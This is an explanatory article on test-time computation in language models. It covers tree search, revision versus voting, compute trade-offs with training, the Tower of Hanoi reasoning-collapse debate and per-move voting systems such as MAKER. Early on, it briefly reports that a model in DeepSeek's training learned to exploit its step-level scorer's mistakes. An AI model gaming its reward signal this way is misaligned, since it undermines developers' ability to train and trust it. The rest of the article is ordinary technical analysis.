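DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing R1 and gave it up. The model split its answers into marked steps, and a value model guided the search. DeepSeek planned to train both models on the solutions the search found, then repeat the process with the improved models. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons why this did not scale. Text allows far more continuations than a chess position, so the researchers limited how many the search could try at each point, which could leave it stuck on mediocre solutions. They also could not train a value model precise enough for the cycle to keep improving the results.

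This failure was in training, so it isn't evidence against tree search in general, though people sometimes cite it that way. According to the report, search can improve answers when a good value model already exists, and these failures don't show that the methods cannot work.

DeepSeek had similar trouble with *step-level scorers*, also called process reward models, which grade each step of a solution. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and harder to label one as right or wrong. Models did not label steps reliably enough, and people could not label enough of them. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

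Partial attempts are also harder to judge when the reasoning is long, because the model may later correct an early mistake. A wrong step is then weak evidence that the final answer will be wrong, and a judge that rejects the attempt at that point may lose a correct answer.

A search can score a partial solution without step labels by having the model finish it several times and counting the right answers. This takes many completions when success is rare. If a partial solution leads to a right answer 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance ($0.95^8$) that eight completions will all fail and make it look worthless. Counting right answers also requires a way to recognise them, which a user with a new question may not have.

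### Why Go was easier to search

In Go, the rules determine what position follows from each move, so a program can simulate many moves ahead, and each one will be legal and have the same effect as in a real game. When a language model adds a line to a proof or an argument, nothing guarantees that the line follows from those before it.

A Go board has 361 points, so there are at most 361 places to play, and a search can consider every legal move. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token line of text has $10^{100}$ possible versions. Most are nonsense that the model would almost never write, but a search still considers only the few continuations it samples.

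Every finished game of Go also has a definite winner, so a program that plays against itself can produce as many correctly labelled games as its developers have the computing power to run. AlphaGo Zero chose its moves in these games by search, and its network learned from the search's choices and the final results. The improved network then made the next searches stronger. DeepMind (2017) reports that the program started with random play and later won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated a human champion. DeepSeek could not reproduce this cycle of search and learning with text.

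The Game of 24 is much closer to Go than to most uses of a language model. It has exact rules, at most 36 choices at each step and a result that anyone can check. GSM8K's problems also have definite answers, but their solutions are free text. This may be why the same model and search method gained about 30 points over separate attempts on the Game of 24 and only 3 to 5 at best on GSM8K. Formal proofs also have exact rules and results, and DeepMind's AlphaProof later applied this kind of search to them.

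Even in Go, search does not correct every error in the value estimate. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that opponents trained specifically to exploit superhuman Go programs can beat them.

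## A small model with more computation against a large model

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used 500 MATH problems to compare giving a small model more computation with using a larger model. The small model was a version of Google's PaLM 2, which is long out of date, but the question and much of the method still apply to current models.

### Spending by difficulty

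Snell and colleagues first looked for the best way to use a fixed amount of computation on each problem. To measure difficulty, they had the model attempt every problem 2,048 times, ranked the problems by success rate, and divided them into five equal groups. For each group, they chose the best method using half of the problems and tested it on the other half.

One method was beam search, a tree search like the one used on the Game of 24. A step-level scorer graded the partial solutions, and at each step the program kept the best quarter and sampled four continuations of each. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew to 256 solutions. The researchers attribute this to errors in the scorer, because some of the solutions it favoured ended in repetitive steps or were only one or two steps long. On the third and fourth groups, beam search beat best-of-*N*. On the hardest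 group, no method made much progress.

For the other method, revision, the researchers trained the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, so that it would learn to correct earlier mistakes. On easy problems, the model did best when it used all the available computation to revise one answer. On harder ones, several separate starts with fewer revisions each worked better, perhaps because a first answer to a hard problem is more likely to take the wrong approach.

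Choosing the method by difficulty matched or beat best-of-*N* with as little as a quarter of the attempts, for example 64 instead of 256 with revision. But these counts exclude the 2,048 attempts used to measure each problem's difficulty, which is eight times 256. Estimating difficulty from the scorer's grades needed no answer key and worked about as well when few attempts were allowed for answering, but it still took 2,048 attempts per problem.

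### Fourteen times the size

The larger model had about 14 times as many weights and gave one answer per problem, without revisions or a scorer. Snell and colleagues allowed both sides the same total computation, including training. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, and answering takes about two per weight for each token written. Let *M* be the ratio of the models' sizes, and let *R* be the number of tokens a model will write over its lifetime divided by the number in its training text. If the small model spends on its answers everything that the larger model would have cost extra, each answer can use

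$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

times the computation of a single attempt. With *M* = 14, that is about 258 attempts per problem when *R* is 0.16, 63 when *R* is 0.79, and 16 when *R* is 22. The less people use a model, the more computation the saving on training can buy for each answer.

In the final version of the paper, Snell and colleagues (2025) also count the computation used to run the scorer. This halves the three values of *R* and leaves the budgets unchanged. The table compares the small model's accuracy with revision to the larger model's accuracy with a single answer. The differences are relative, so a rise from 50% to 60% would appear as +20%.

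| Problems | About 258 attempts | About 63 attempts | About 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +21.6% | +16.7% | +5.4% |
| Medium | +27.8% | +3.5% | −24.3% |
| Hard | +11.8% | −11.9% | −37.2% |

The small model outperformed the large one on easy problems at every budget, but on hard problems only at the largest. Beam search did worse than revision, with results ranging from 19.1% better than the larger model on easy problems at the largest budget to 52.9% worse on hard problems at the smallest. For the most difficult questions, Snell and colleagues recommend using computation for training instead. As with Galanti and colleagues' coding models, the comparison does not show which model would do better with equal help.

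*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later reported an even larger gap, with a 1-billion-weight model outscoring a 405-billion-weight one on MATH-500 after the researchers fitted the search method to the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. A 7-billion-weight model beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on both MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. All of these problems have short answers that are easy to grade, and the results rely on a scorer trained for mathematics.

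### Five cheap models against Claude Opus 5.5

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested a wider range of work and measured its cost in dollars. Their SELF-POT benchmark has 350 tasks: 60 competition maths problems, 100 programming-contest problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps, and 30 command-line tasks. Five cheap reasoning models tried the tasks with different amounts of computation. For comparison, Anthropic's more expensive Claude Opus 5.5 answered each one once. The researchers fixed the set of tasks in advance and counted the cost of every model call, including calls that only criticised or selected answers.

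For maths and programming, the study compared a single answer with three other procedures. In the first, the model made two attempts, and one was selected by a vote or by using the problem's public examples. In the second, it made three attempts, read them all and chose one. In the third, it criticised its answer and revised it if it found a fault.

This kind of retrying is not possible in apps and command lines, because each action changes the environment. There, the model instead drafted several plans and selected one to carry out, or reviewed its progress after every two turns.

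DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the strongest of the five cheap models. The table gives its accuracy and average cost per task beside those of Opus:

| Tasks | Opus, one answer | Flash, one answer | Flash, best result with more computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.0% ($0.103) | 76.7% ($0.051) | 86.7% ($0.176) |
| Programming | 93.0% ($0.028) | 99.0% ($0.013) | 99.0% ($0.027) |
| App workflows | 92.5% ($0.097) | 48.7% ($0.020) | 51.2% ($0.020) |
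| Command line | 43.3% ($1.930) | 10.0% ($0.307) | 10.0% ($0.363) |

On mathematics, Flash with three attempts cost 70% more than Opus and was still less accurate. Flash costs $1.20 per million tokens written and Opus costs $20, but at those prices a single Flash answer must have averaged about 42,000 tokens and an Opus answer about 5,000. The longer answers offset much of Flash's price advantage even before a second attempt. DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours, which would bring the cost of Flash with three attempts down to $0.088, slightly below that of Opus.

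Better selection would not have closed the gap either. At least one of Flash's three attempts was right on 54 of the 60 problems, and Flash chose a right answer on 52 of those 54. Perfect selection would have given 90%, below the 95% that Opus reached with one answer per problem. More attempts might have found more right answers, but they would have cost more.

The improvement from 46 to 52 problems is also uncertain, because Yang and colleagues ran each procedure only once per task. The change is statistically significant on its own, but not after correction for the study's 44 comparisons. Across all five cheap models, making three attempts and choosing one raised maths accuracy by an average of 4.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 7.7. GLM-5 reached 68.3% this way, at six times the cost of Opus.

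Flash's gain on app workflows was probably chance. Compared with the ordinary procedure, choosing between two plans let it complete 34 workflows it had failed, but it failed 30 it had completed. Reviewing its work every two turns clearly hurt, reducing completed workflows from 78 to 55. Some other models could rarely follow the planning procedure, and MiniMax M2.5 failed at some stage of it on 159 of 160 workflows. These results therefore don't show whether choosing among sound plans would help. The study also did not try repeated complete attempts, which would have required resetting the apps.

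On programming, Flash beat Opus with a single answer at about half the cost. However, six of the seven programs that Opus got wrong used numpy, a common Python library missing from the grading system. With numpy installed, Opus scored 99%, the same as Flash. The limit on what weak models can gain from resampling hardly matters here, because Flash matched Opus without resampling.

### Correct programs that nobody submitted

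Choosing among three programs seemed to make programming results worse for most of the cheap models. With 100 problems each, the five models together solved 419 of 500 cases when they gave one answer and 376 when the answer was chosen from three programs, a drop of 8.6 percentage points.

At least one of the three programs was correct in 457 of the 500 cases, but the procedure failed to submit a correct one in 81 of those. In 17 of the 81, the model selected a wrong or empty program. In the other 64, the procedure ended without a valid choice, so the evaluation software submitted nothing, which counted as a failure. Even in the 359 cases where every recorded program was correct, the procedure submitted a correct one only 315 times.

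Yang and colleagues replayed the saved results with one change. If the model made no usable choice, the software submitted the first non-empty program. This raised the total to 437, or 3.6 points above single answers, without changing the cost. Some of the 3.6-point gain may come from replacing attempts that had produced no program.

Choosing the program that passed the most public examples did better still, solving 453 cases, four short of the maximum. It also cost 12% to 49% less because the model did not have to judge the programs. GLM-5's results varied widely depending on how the same programs were handled. It solved 66 problems with one answer, 55 when it had to choose among three programs, 78 when the software could fall back on the first program, and 87 when the choice was based on the public examples.

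The researchers devised these rules after seeing the failures, but the rules use only information available before grading. On mathematics, which has no public examples, the fallback recovered one answer. Across 292 sets of three maths answers, judging with the fallback chose correctly in 186 and voting did so in 182, a difference that could be due to chance. Voting cost 12% to 21% less than judging.

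### When revision helps

A revision can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after revision is $p(1-d) + (1-p)r$. Subtracting the original accuracy *p* gives the identity that Yang and colleagues use:

$$\text{gain} = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

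Before revising, Flash had answered 46 of the 60 maths problems correctly. Revision corrected 2 of the 14 wrong answers and spoiled none of the right ones, so

$$\text{gain} = \frac{14}{60}\cdot\frac{2}{14} - \frac{46}{60}\cdot 0 = \frac{2}{60} \approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

In one of the two successes, Flash's first attempt had run out of tokens before giving an answer, so the revision had no mistake to correct.

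Let $p$ be the share of a model's first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and $d$ the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Revision raises accuracy only if $p$ is below $r/(r+d)$, because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones that revision can make wrong. If $r$ is 30% and $d$ is 10%, revision helps a model whose first answers are right less than 75% of the time and lowers the accuracy of a model that is right more often.

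The model that Snell and colleagues trained to revise its answers turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones. The earlier answers in its training sequences were all wrong, so it had never learned to leave a right one alone. At that rate, a model that is right half the time must correct more than 38% of its wrong answers to become more accurate. The researchers therefore used a vote or a scorer to choose among all the answers in the sequence, instead of always returning the last one.

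The newer reasoning models in SELF-POT spoiled far fewer answers, but they also corrected few. Only Flash and Qwen3-Next could hold enough text to run the full revision procedure. Over 320 maths and programming answers, they corrected 2 of 68 wrong ones and spoiled 2 of 252 right ones, leaving the total unchanged. One of the spoiled answers was due to another software failure. Flash used up all its tokens criticising a correct program, and the software submitted nothing.

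### Revision or another attempt?

Even when revision improves accuracy, using the same number of tokens for separate attempts might improve it more. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested this with three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. For each method, Mirzaei counted every token the model wrote, including criticism, and estimated the accuracy of a vote among separate attempts using the same number of tokens.

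Voting reliably beat the more elaborate method in 10 of the 36 comparisons and reliably lost in none. Only two of those 10 results remain significant under a stricter correction for all 36 tests. Still, the methods in which a model judged or rewrote its own answers did worse than voting in all 18 of their comparisons.

One of these methods, Self-Refine, has the model criticise and rewrite its answer three times. The 7-billion-weight model had these results:

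| Questions | One answer | Self-Refine | Vote with as many tokens as Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.7% (291 tokens) | 88.7% (1,374 tokens) | 92.3% |
| MATH-500 | 66.7% (543 tokens) | 66.7% (2,627 tokens) | 73.0% |

Self-Refine used almost five times as many tokens as a single answer, with the same accuracy. The advantage of voting on MATH-500 is somewhat exaggerated because Mirzaei cut every response off at 1,024 tokens. A vote can still succeed when some attempts are unfinished, but an unfinished single answer counts as wrong. On the 109 questions that every method answered, the advantage shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer statistically reliable.

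Reflexion, a method that revises an answer only if the model marks it wrong, looked good on the smallest model because it used little computation. That model marked none of its 300 first answers wrong, so Reflexion never revised anything. When Mirzaei forced it to revise, its accuracy fell below that of voting with the same amount of computation.

Snell and colleagues had found a slight advantage for revision over separate attempts. The results probably differ because they trained their model to revise, while Mirzaei's models were only told to. Both studies concern mathematics, and revision might compare better on essays, where voting isn't possible.

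Model size affects how well a model can choose among its own answers. When the 1.5-billion-weight model picked one of its eight attempts, it scored 8.0 points lower on GSM8K and 11.3 points lower on MATH-500 than a vote among the same eight. For the 7-billion-weight model, the differences were 2.0 and 1.3 points, within the range of chance. The near tie between judging and voting in SELF-POT fits this pattern.

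### The exchange rate with training

Several researchers have tried to estimate how much answer-time computation it takes to replace a given amount of training. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) gave rough ranges for improving on models such as GPT-4:

| Kind of task | Reduction in training computation | Increase in computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
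| Tasks that break into a sequence of steps | about 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks whose answers are cheap to check | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |

The first row excludes tasks that need particular facts or narrow skills, such as rhyming. The evidence for the last row comes only from programming and formal proofs. Epoch AI based its estimates on several techniques, including repeated attempts by AlphaCode and tree search in the board game Hex. Near perfect play in Hex, a program needed both a well-trained network and a long search, so one could no longer replace the other. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that ten times more computation per answer is worth roughly three to ten times more training. That figure rests partly on the same Epoch AI work, so it does not independently confirm Epoch AI's estimates.

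*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a newer estimate. MIRI's governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Such a limit would restrain AI less if developers could make up for the missing training with more computation at answer time.

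Ruiloba Portilla sorted published benchmark results by the model's training computation and the number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each category. On the science questions of GPQA-diamond, models trained with about $10^{25}$ operations needed 111,300 tokens to reach a score of 70%, while models trained with a tenth as many needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

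The trade-off looks even better when measured in arithmetic operations instead of tokens, because a smaller model does fewer operations per token. Under the usual scaling rule, the best model size grows with the square root of training computation. A model with a tenth of the training computation would then have about a third of the weights, so generating 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.6 times as many operations. These figures are only a rough guide, because real models often depart from this rule and the comparison mixes models of different ages and designs.

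The exchange is also limited to scores that the less-trained models can reach. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens in every period, although newer models could usually use more tokens before that happened. Models with more training scored higher at every token budget.

The rate varies widely between tasks. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, each additional token raised the larger gpt-oss model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller one's, while on another benchmark, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally gained more per token on harder benchmarks. The analysis concludes at one point that answer-time computation replaces training most effectively on hard, long tasks, but this result suggests the opposite, because giving both models more tokens would widen the larger model's lead on those tasks.

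Reinforcement learning, the further training that teaches models to reason, may substitute for answer-time computation at a different rate than ordinary training does. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses a comparison by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's published graphs for the AIME competition. A hundredfold increase in answer-time computation raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that pace, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. According to the article, the comparison may not support strong conclusions because it relies on a few points read from graphs without numbers on the horizontal axis.

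A developer who expects to use many attempts can also plan for them during training. One attempt by a model with 70 billion weights takes as much computation as 70 attempts by a model with 1 billion. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) searched for the combination of model size, training text and number of attempts that gives the best results for fixed amounts of training and answering computation. They found that it is best to train a much smaller model on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per weight. They confirmed this by training such models, but all had fewer than a billion weights, and their forecasts extend to much larger training runs. They measured success by coverage, so their advice assumes that there is a way to pick out the correct attempt.

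## Towers of Hanoi: long chains of small steps

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks stands on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, then the *n* − 1 on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has $2^n - 1$ moves. Five disks take 31 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

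Each move is easy to find. Every other move shifts the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction. The move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is. For a solver that has this rule, the only difficulty is following it many times without a mistake.

### The collapse at eight disks

Researchers at Apple tested reasoning models from early 2025 on this puzzle and three others (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). They chose puzzles because adding pieces makes them harder and a simulator can check every move. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3, the ordinary model it was built on. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 answers per model for each size of puzzle. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A solution could be longer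 than necessary, but a single illegal move made it a failure.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero, and allowing more attempts did not raise the share of puzzles solved at least once. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles but collapsed at nine.

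Two findings suggested that the length of the solutions did not fully explain the failures. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were mostly far below the token limit. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models cannot reason in a general way beyond a certain complexity.

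### Were the tests fair?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, is the best-known reply. One of its objections was that long solutions exceed the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution 82,000, so a limit of 64,000 can't explain failures at eight disks. An earlier version had put the largest puzzle whose solution would fit at six or seven disks, because it assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. After correcting this, Lawsen argued that the models choose to stop early, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

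Stopping early may explain some failures, but it can't explain wrong moves. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 needed for ten. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, repeated the test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, yet the Claude and DeepSeek models still collapsed, though the researchers ran each test only once.

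Lawsen correctly objected that the Apple researchers had counted models' failures on unsolvable versions of another puzzle, River Crossing. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own is present. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. The researchers have since dropped those versions, and point out that the models they tested already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. But when Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, it had little trouble with two-person boats, the kind used in the three-pair puzzle. It also reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

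Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials to give a reliable success rate. Asking for a program is the better way to get the moves. But this program is a standard textbook exercise that models have probably seen many times in training, and writing it doesn't show that a model can carry out the method itself. In the Apple experiment, giving models the method did not improve their results.

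Shorter answers did not help much either. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, and it still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. Su and colleagues gave models a tool that carried out each move, blocked illegal ones and showed the new position. With this tool, the models failed on smaller puzzles than before, again often by going in circles.

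### What a small error rate does

A sudden collapse does not require a sudden loss of ability. If each move is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a solution of *s* moves is right with probability $p^s$. An extra disk roughly doubles *s*, and so roughly squares the chance of success. With one mistake per hundred moves on average, the chances are:

| Disks | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
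|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 |
| Chance of a perfect solution | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.003% |

However, assuming a constant error rate is too simple. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost perfectly, and got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied the pattern on eight repetitive tasks, such as adding long numbers and reversing lists, with about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first *c* moves with ten disks and gave a rule that determines which disk to move at each step. They labelled the disks in random order so that memorised solutions would not help. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, although the task no longer required planning.

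The formula $p^s$ fitted their data badly, because errors at different points in an answer are related. In their explanation, the model doesn't pick out the relevant earlier tokens quite precisely. These small inaccuracies add up over the length of the task, and a wrong token appears once the total crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which errors can go. If there are two directions, it reduces to

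$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

With *r* = 0.00008, for example, accuracy is 99% at 50 moves, 71% at 100 and 27% at 200. The curve stays nearly flat and then drops, much as the models' scores did.

The general formula fitted three models well on most tasks, but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. A good fit with two adjustable numbers does not prove the explanation is right, but it weakens the case that reasoning collapses, because accumulating noise would produce the same scores.

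### A vote on every move

If small errors are the problem, a system can correct them before they accumulate. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the 20-disk puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without long reasoning. Their system, MAKER, repeats the same procedure for each move:

1. A program gives the model the rule for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position. It asks for one move and the position that results. The model sees nothing else of what went before.
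2. The program discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or not in the required format, and asks again.
3. It counts identical answers until one of them is *k* votes ahead of every other.
4. It accepts the winning answer and passes the new position to the next call.

The method discards overlong or misformatted answers because a confused model tends to produce them. Roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so removing them hardly changed the average error rate. It helped mainly by reducing the number of moves whose first two votes were both wrong.

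The chance that a vote picks the right move has a short derivation. Let *p* be the chance that one answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers agree with each other. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* right ones, and its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and the reverse. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by *k*, with probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The first probability is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times the second, whatever *w* is. Since every winning sequence has exactly one such mirror image, these are also the overall odds in favour of the right answer. The chance of getting all *s* moves right is therefore

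$$\left[\,1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\,\right]^{-s}$$

With *k* = 1 the first vote decides, and the formula gives $p^s$ again. For the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, the chances of a perfect solution are:

| Required lead | 1 wrong answer in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single answer) | $10^{-456}$ | $10^{-4577}$ | $10^{-47980}$ |
| 2 votes | 35% | $10^{-46}$ | $10^{-5588}$ |
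| 3 votes | 99.9% | 34% | $10^{-624}$ |
| 4 votes | over 99.9% | 99% | $10^{-69}$ |
| 8 votes | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

At an error rate of 1 in 100, reaching a four-vote lead takes about 4.1 votes per move on average. Roughly four times as many calls therefore make success nearly certain on a task that would otherwise be hopeless. Increasing the required lead by one vote lets the system handle about 99 times as many moves with the same reliability, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

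Voting on single moves matters a great deal. A vote among complete solutions, like the vote among final answers to olympiad problems, would fail because practically none of the solutions would be right. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, with *p* = 0.99 and the same lead, having each call produce 100 moves would take 2.7 times as much computation as having it produce one. Producing 1,000 moves per call would take about 23,000 times as much, because two answers would so rarely match.

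Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rates of several models on a sample of moves and worked out which would finish the puzzle most cheaply. Reasoning models did not make few enough mistakes per move to justify their price. The team chose gpt-4.1-mini and accepted a move once it led by three votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, and nearly all the computation went into the first three votes on each move.

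### One hard move is enough

The formula assumes that every move is equally hard. If some moves are harder than others, the overall success rate is the product of the success rates for each move, so one low rate is enough to make it low. More votes help only on moves where the right answer is the model's most likely one. If the model gets a particular move right only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right move 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten reduces that to 2%.

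In the 20-disk run, move 10,241 came close to being such a case and took 18 votes. The position was given as three lists of disks, each from bottom to top. In the published wrong answers, the model read one list backwards, took disk 14 for the top disk instead of disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto it. Some of these answers put the 13 at the beginning of the list and others at the end, so they counted as different answers and the votes for the wrong move were split.

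The method usually failed when Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried it on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which rows of red and blue checkers have to change places along a line. With 12 of each colour, the solution has only 168 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no mistakes on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. It tended to lose count in a long row of identical checkers and leave one out. With one call per move it never solved the puzzle, and voting with a lead of three raised its success rate only to 16%.

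Pushkin and Abbé then had the model write out the next eight moves whenever its votes disagreed, and combined predictions of the same move made from different starting positions. This raised the success rate to 56%, but used about 5.6 million tokens per solution, against 1.3 million for voting alone. Counting the checkers in each position might also have worked, with far fewer tokens. MAKER has a similar check, which rejects any position that does not list all 20 disks exactly once. A count would have caught o4-mini's most common mistake, but Pushkin and Abbé did not include one in the voting method they tested. They also found that different models have trouble with different moves, so a vote among several models might help too.

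People also supplied much of what made the 20-disk run possible. Every prompt contained the rule for choosing moves, and the researchers decided in advance that each step would be one move. They knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the error rate and set the required lead. MAKER therefore shows that a model can reliably carry out a known method, which is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could find the method. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini propose how to split each problem and used voting to choose among the proposals as well. With enough votes, the model multiplied five-digit numbers without error and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers.

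### What written steps add

Voting makes a step more reliable, and chaining steps together lets a model do longer computations that it otherwise could not. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that a transformer that must answer at once can solve only problems in a class called TC0, because it has a fixed number of layers. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a number of components that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Each component computes something simple, such as whether all, any or a majority of its inputs are 1.

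Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times and lists the shuffles, and the task is to say where each cup ends up. A person would follow the list one shuffle at a time. A circuit needs fewer steps in sequence if it combines the shuffles in pairs, then combines the results, and so on, but the number of layers still grows with the logarithm of the list's length. The problems such circuits can solve form the class NC1, and the cup problem is among the hardest of them. Most computer scientists believe that some NC1 problems are outside TC0, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer that answers at once can solve the cup problem for lists of every length, whatever its weights.

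Written steps remove this obstacle. The model can write down the arrangement after each shuffle, so that each pass through the layers has to deal with only one shuffle. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves a general version: the 2024 paper shows that with *T* written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with *T* components can. Merrill and Sabharwal relate the number of steps to standard classes of problems:

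| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | At most problems that need memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can, such as the cup problem, and some harder problems |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

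A transformer can simulate any computer program if there is no limit on the number of steps, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarises. These results assume slightly idealised transformers. They show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them or that the model makes no mistakes.

The models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi are evidence of unreliable execution, not of too few layers. The rule in Raju and Netrapalli's prompt gives the disk for move number *n* from the position of the last 1 in *n* written in binary, without working through the earlier moves, so the puzzle is not an example of the TC0 limit.

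Voting over immediate answers does not lift the limit. Suppose a transformer answers the same yes-or-no question many times, each time immediately, and a program returns the majority answer. As long as the number of attempts grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, the attempts together form one large circuit. This circuit is wider than the circuit for a single attempt but no deeper, because the attempts run side by side. Counting the votes adds only a few layers, because components in TC0 circuits can compute majorities.

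The attempts also use random draws, which an ordinary circuit does not have, but these can be removed. Suppose the vote is right with a probability of at least two thirds on every input. Repeating the procedure a number of times proportional to *n* and taking the majority result brings the chance of an error on any one input below $2^{-n}$. There are $2^n$ inputs of *n* bits, so on average the repeated procedure errs on fewer than one of them. At least one set of draws must therefore give the right answer on every input. Building those draws into the circuit leaves an ordinary circuit of fixed depth, so the problem was already in TC0.

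The best draws may differ for each input length, so the argument needs a slightly stronger assumption, also widely believed, that NC1 contains problems outside TC0 even when each length can have its own circuit. Under that assumption, no practical number of votes among immediate answers solves the cup problem reliably on every input. A vote may still do well on most inputs, or on short lists. MAKER avoids this limit because it holds its votes in sequence, with each winning position becoming the input to the next call. The whole run is therefore a serial computation more than a million steps long.

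## Questions of fact, and tasks where longer thinking does harm

On the Tower of Hanoi, models had all the information they needed but failed to carry out the steps. Short factual questions, by contrast, require little reasoning, so a correct answer depends mainly on whether the model learned the fact in training.

### The number on a fire station

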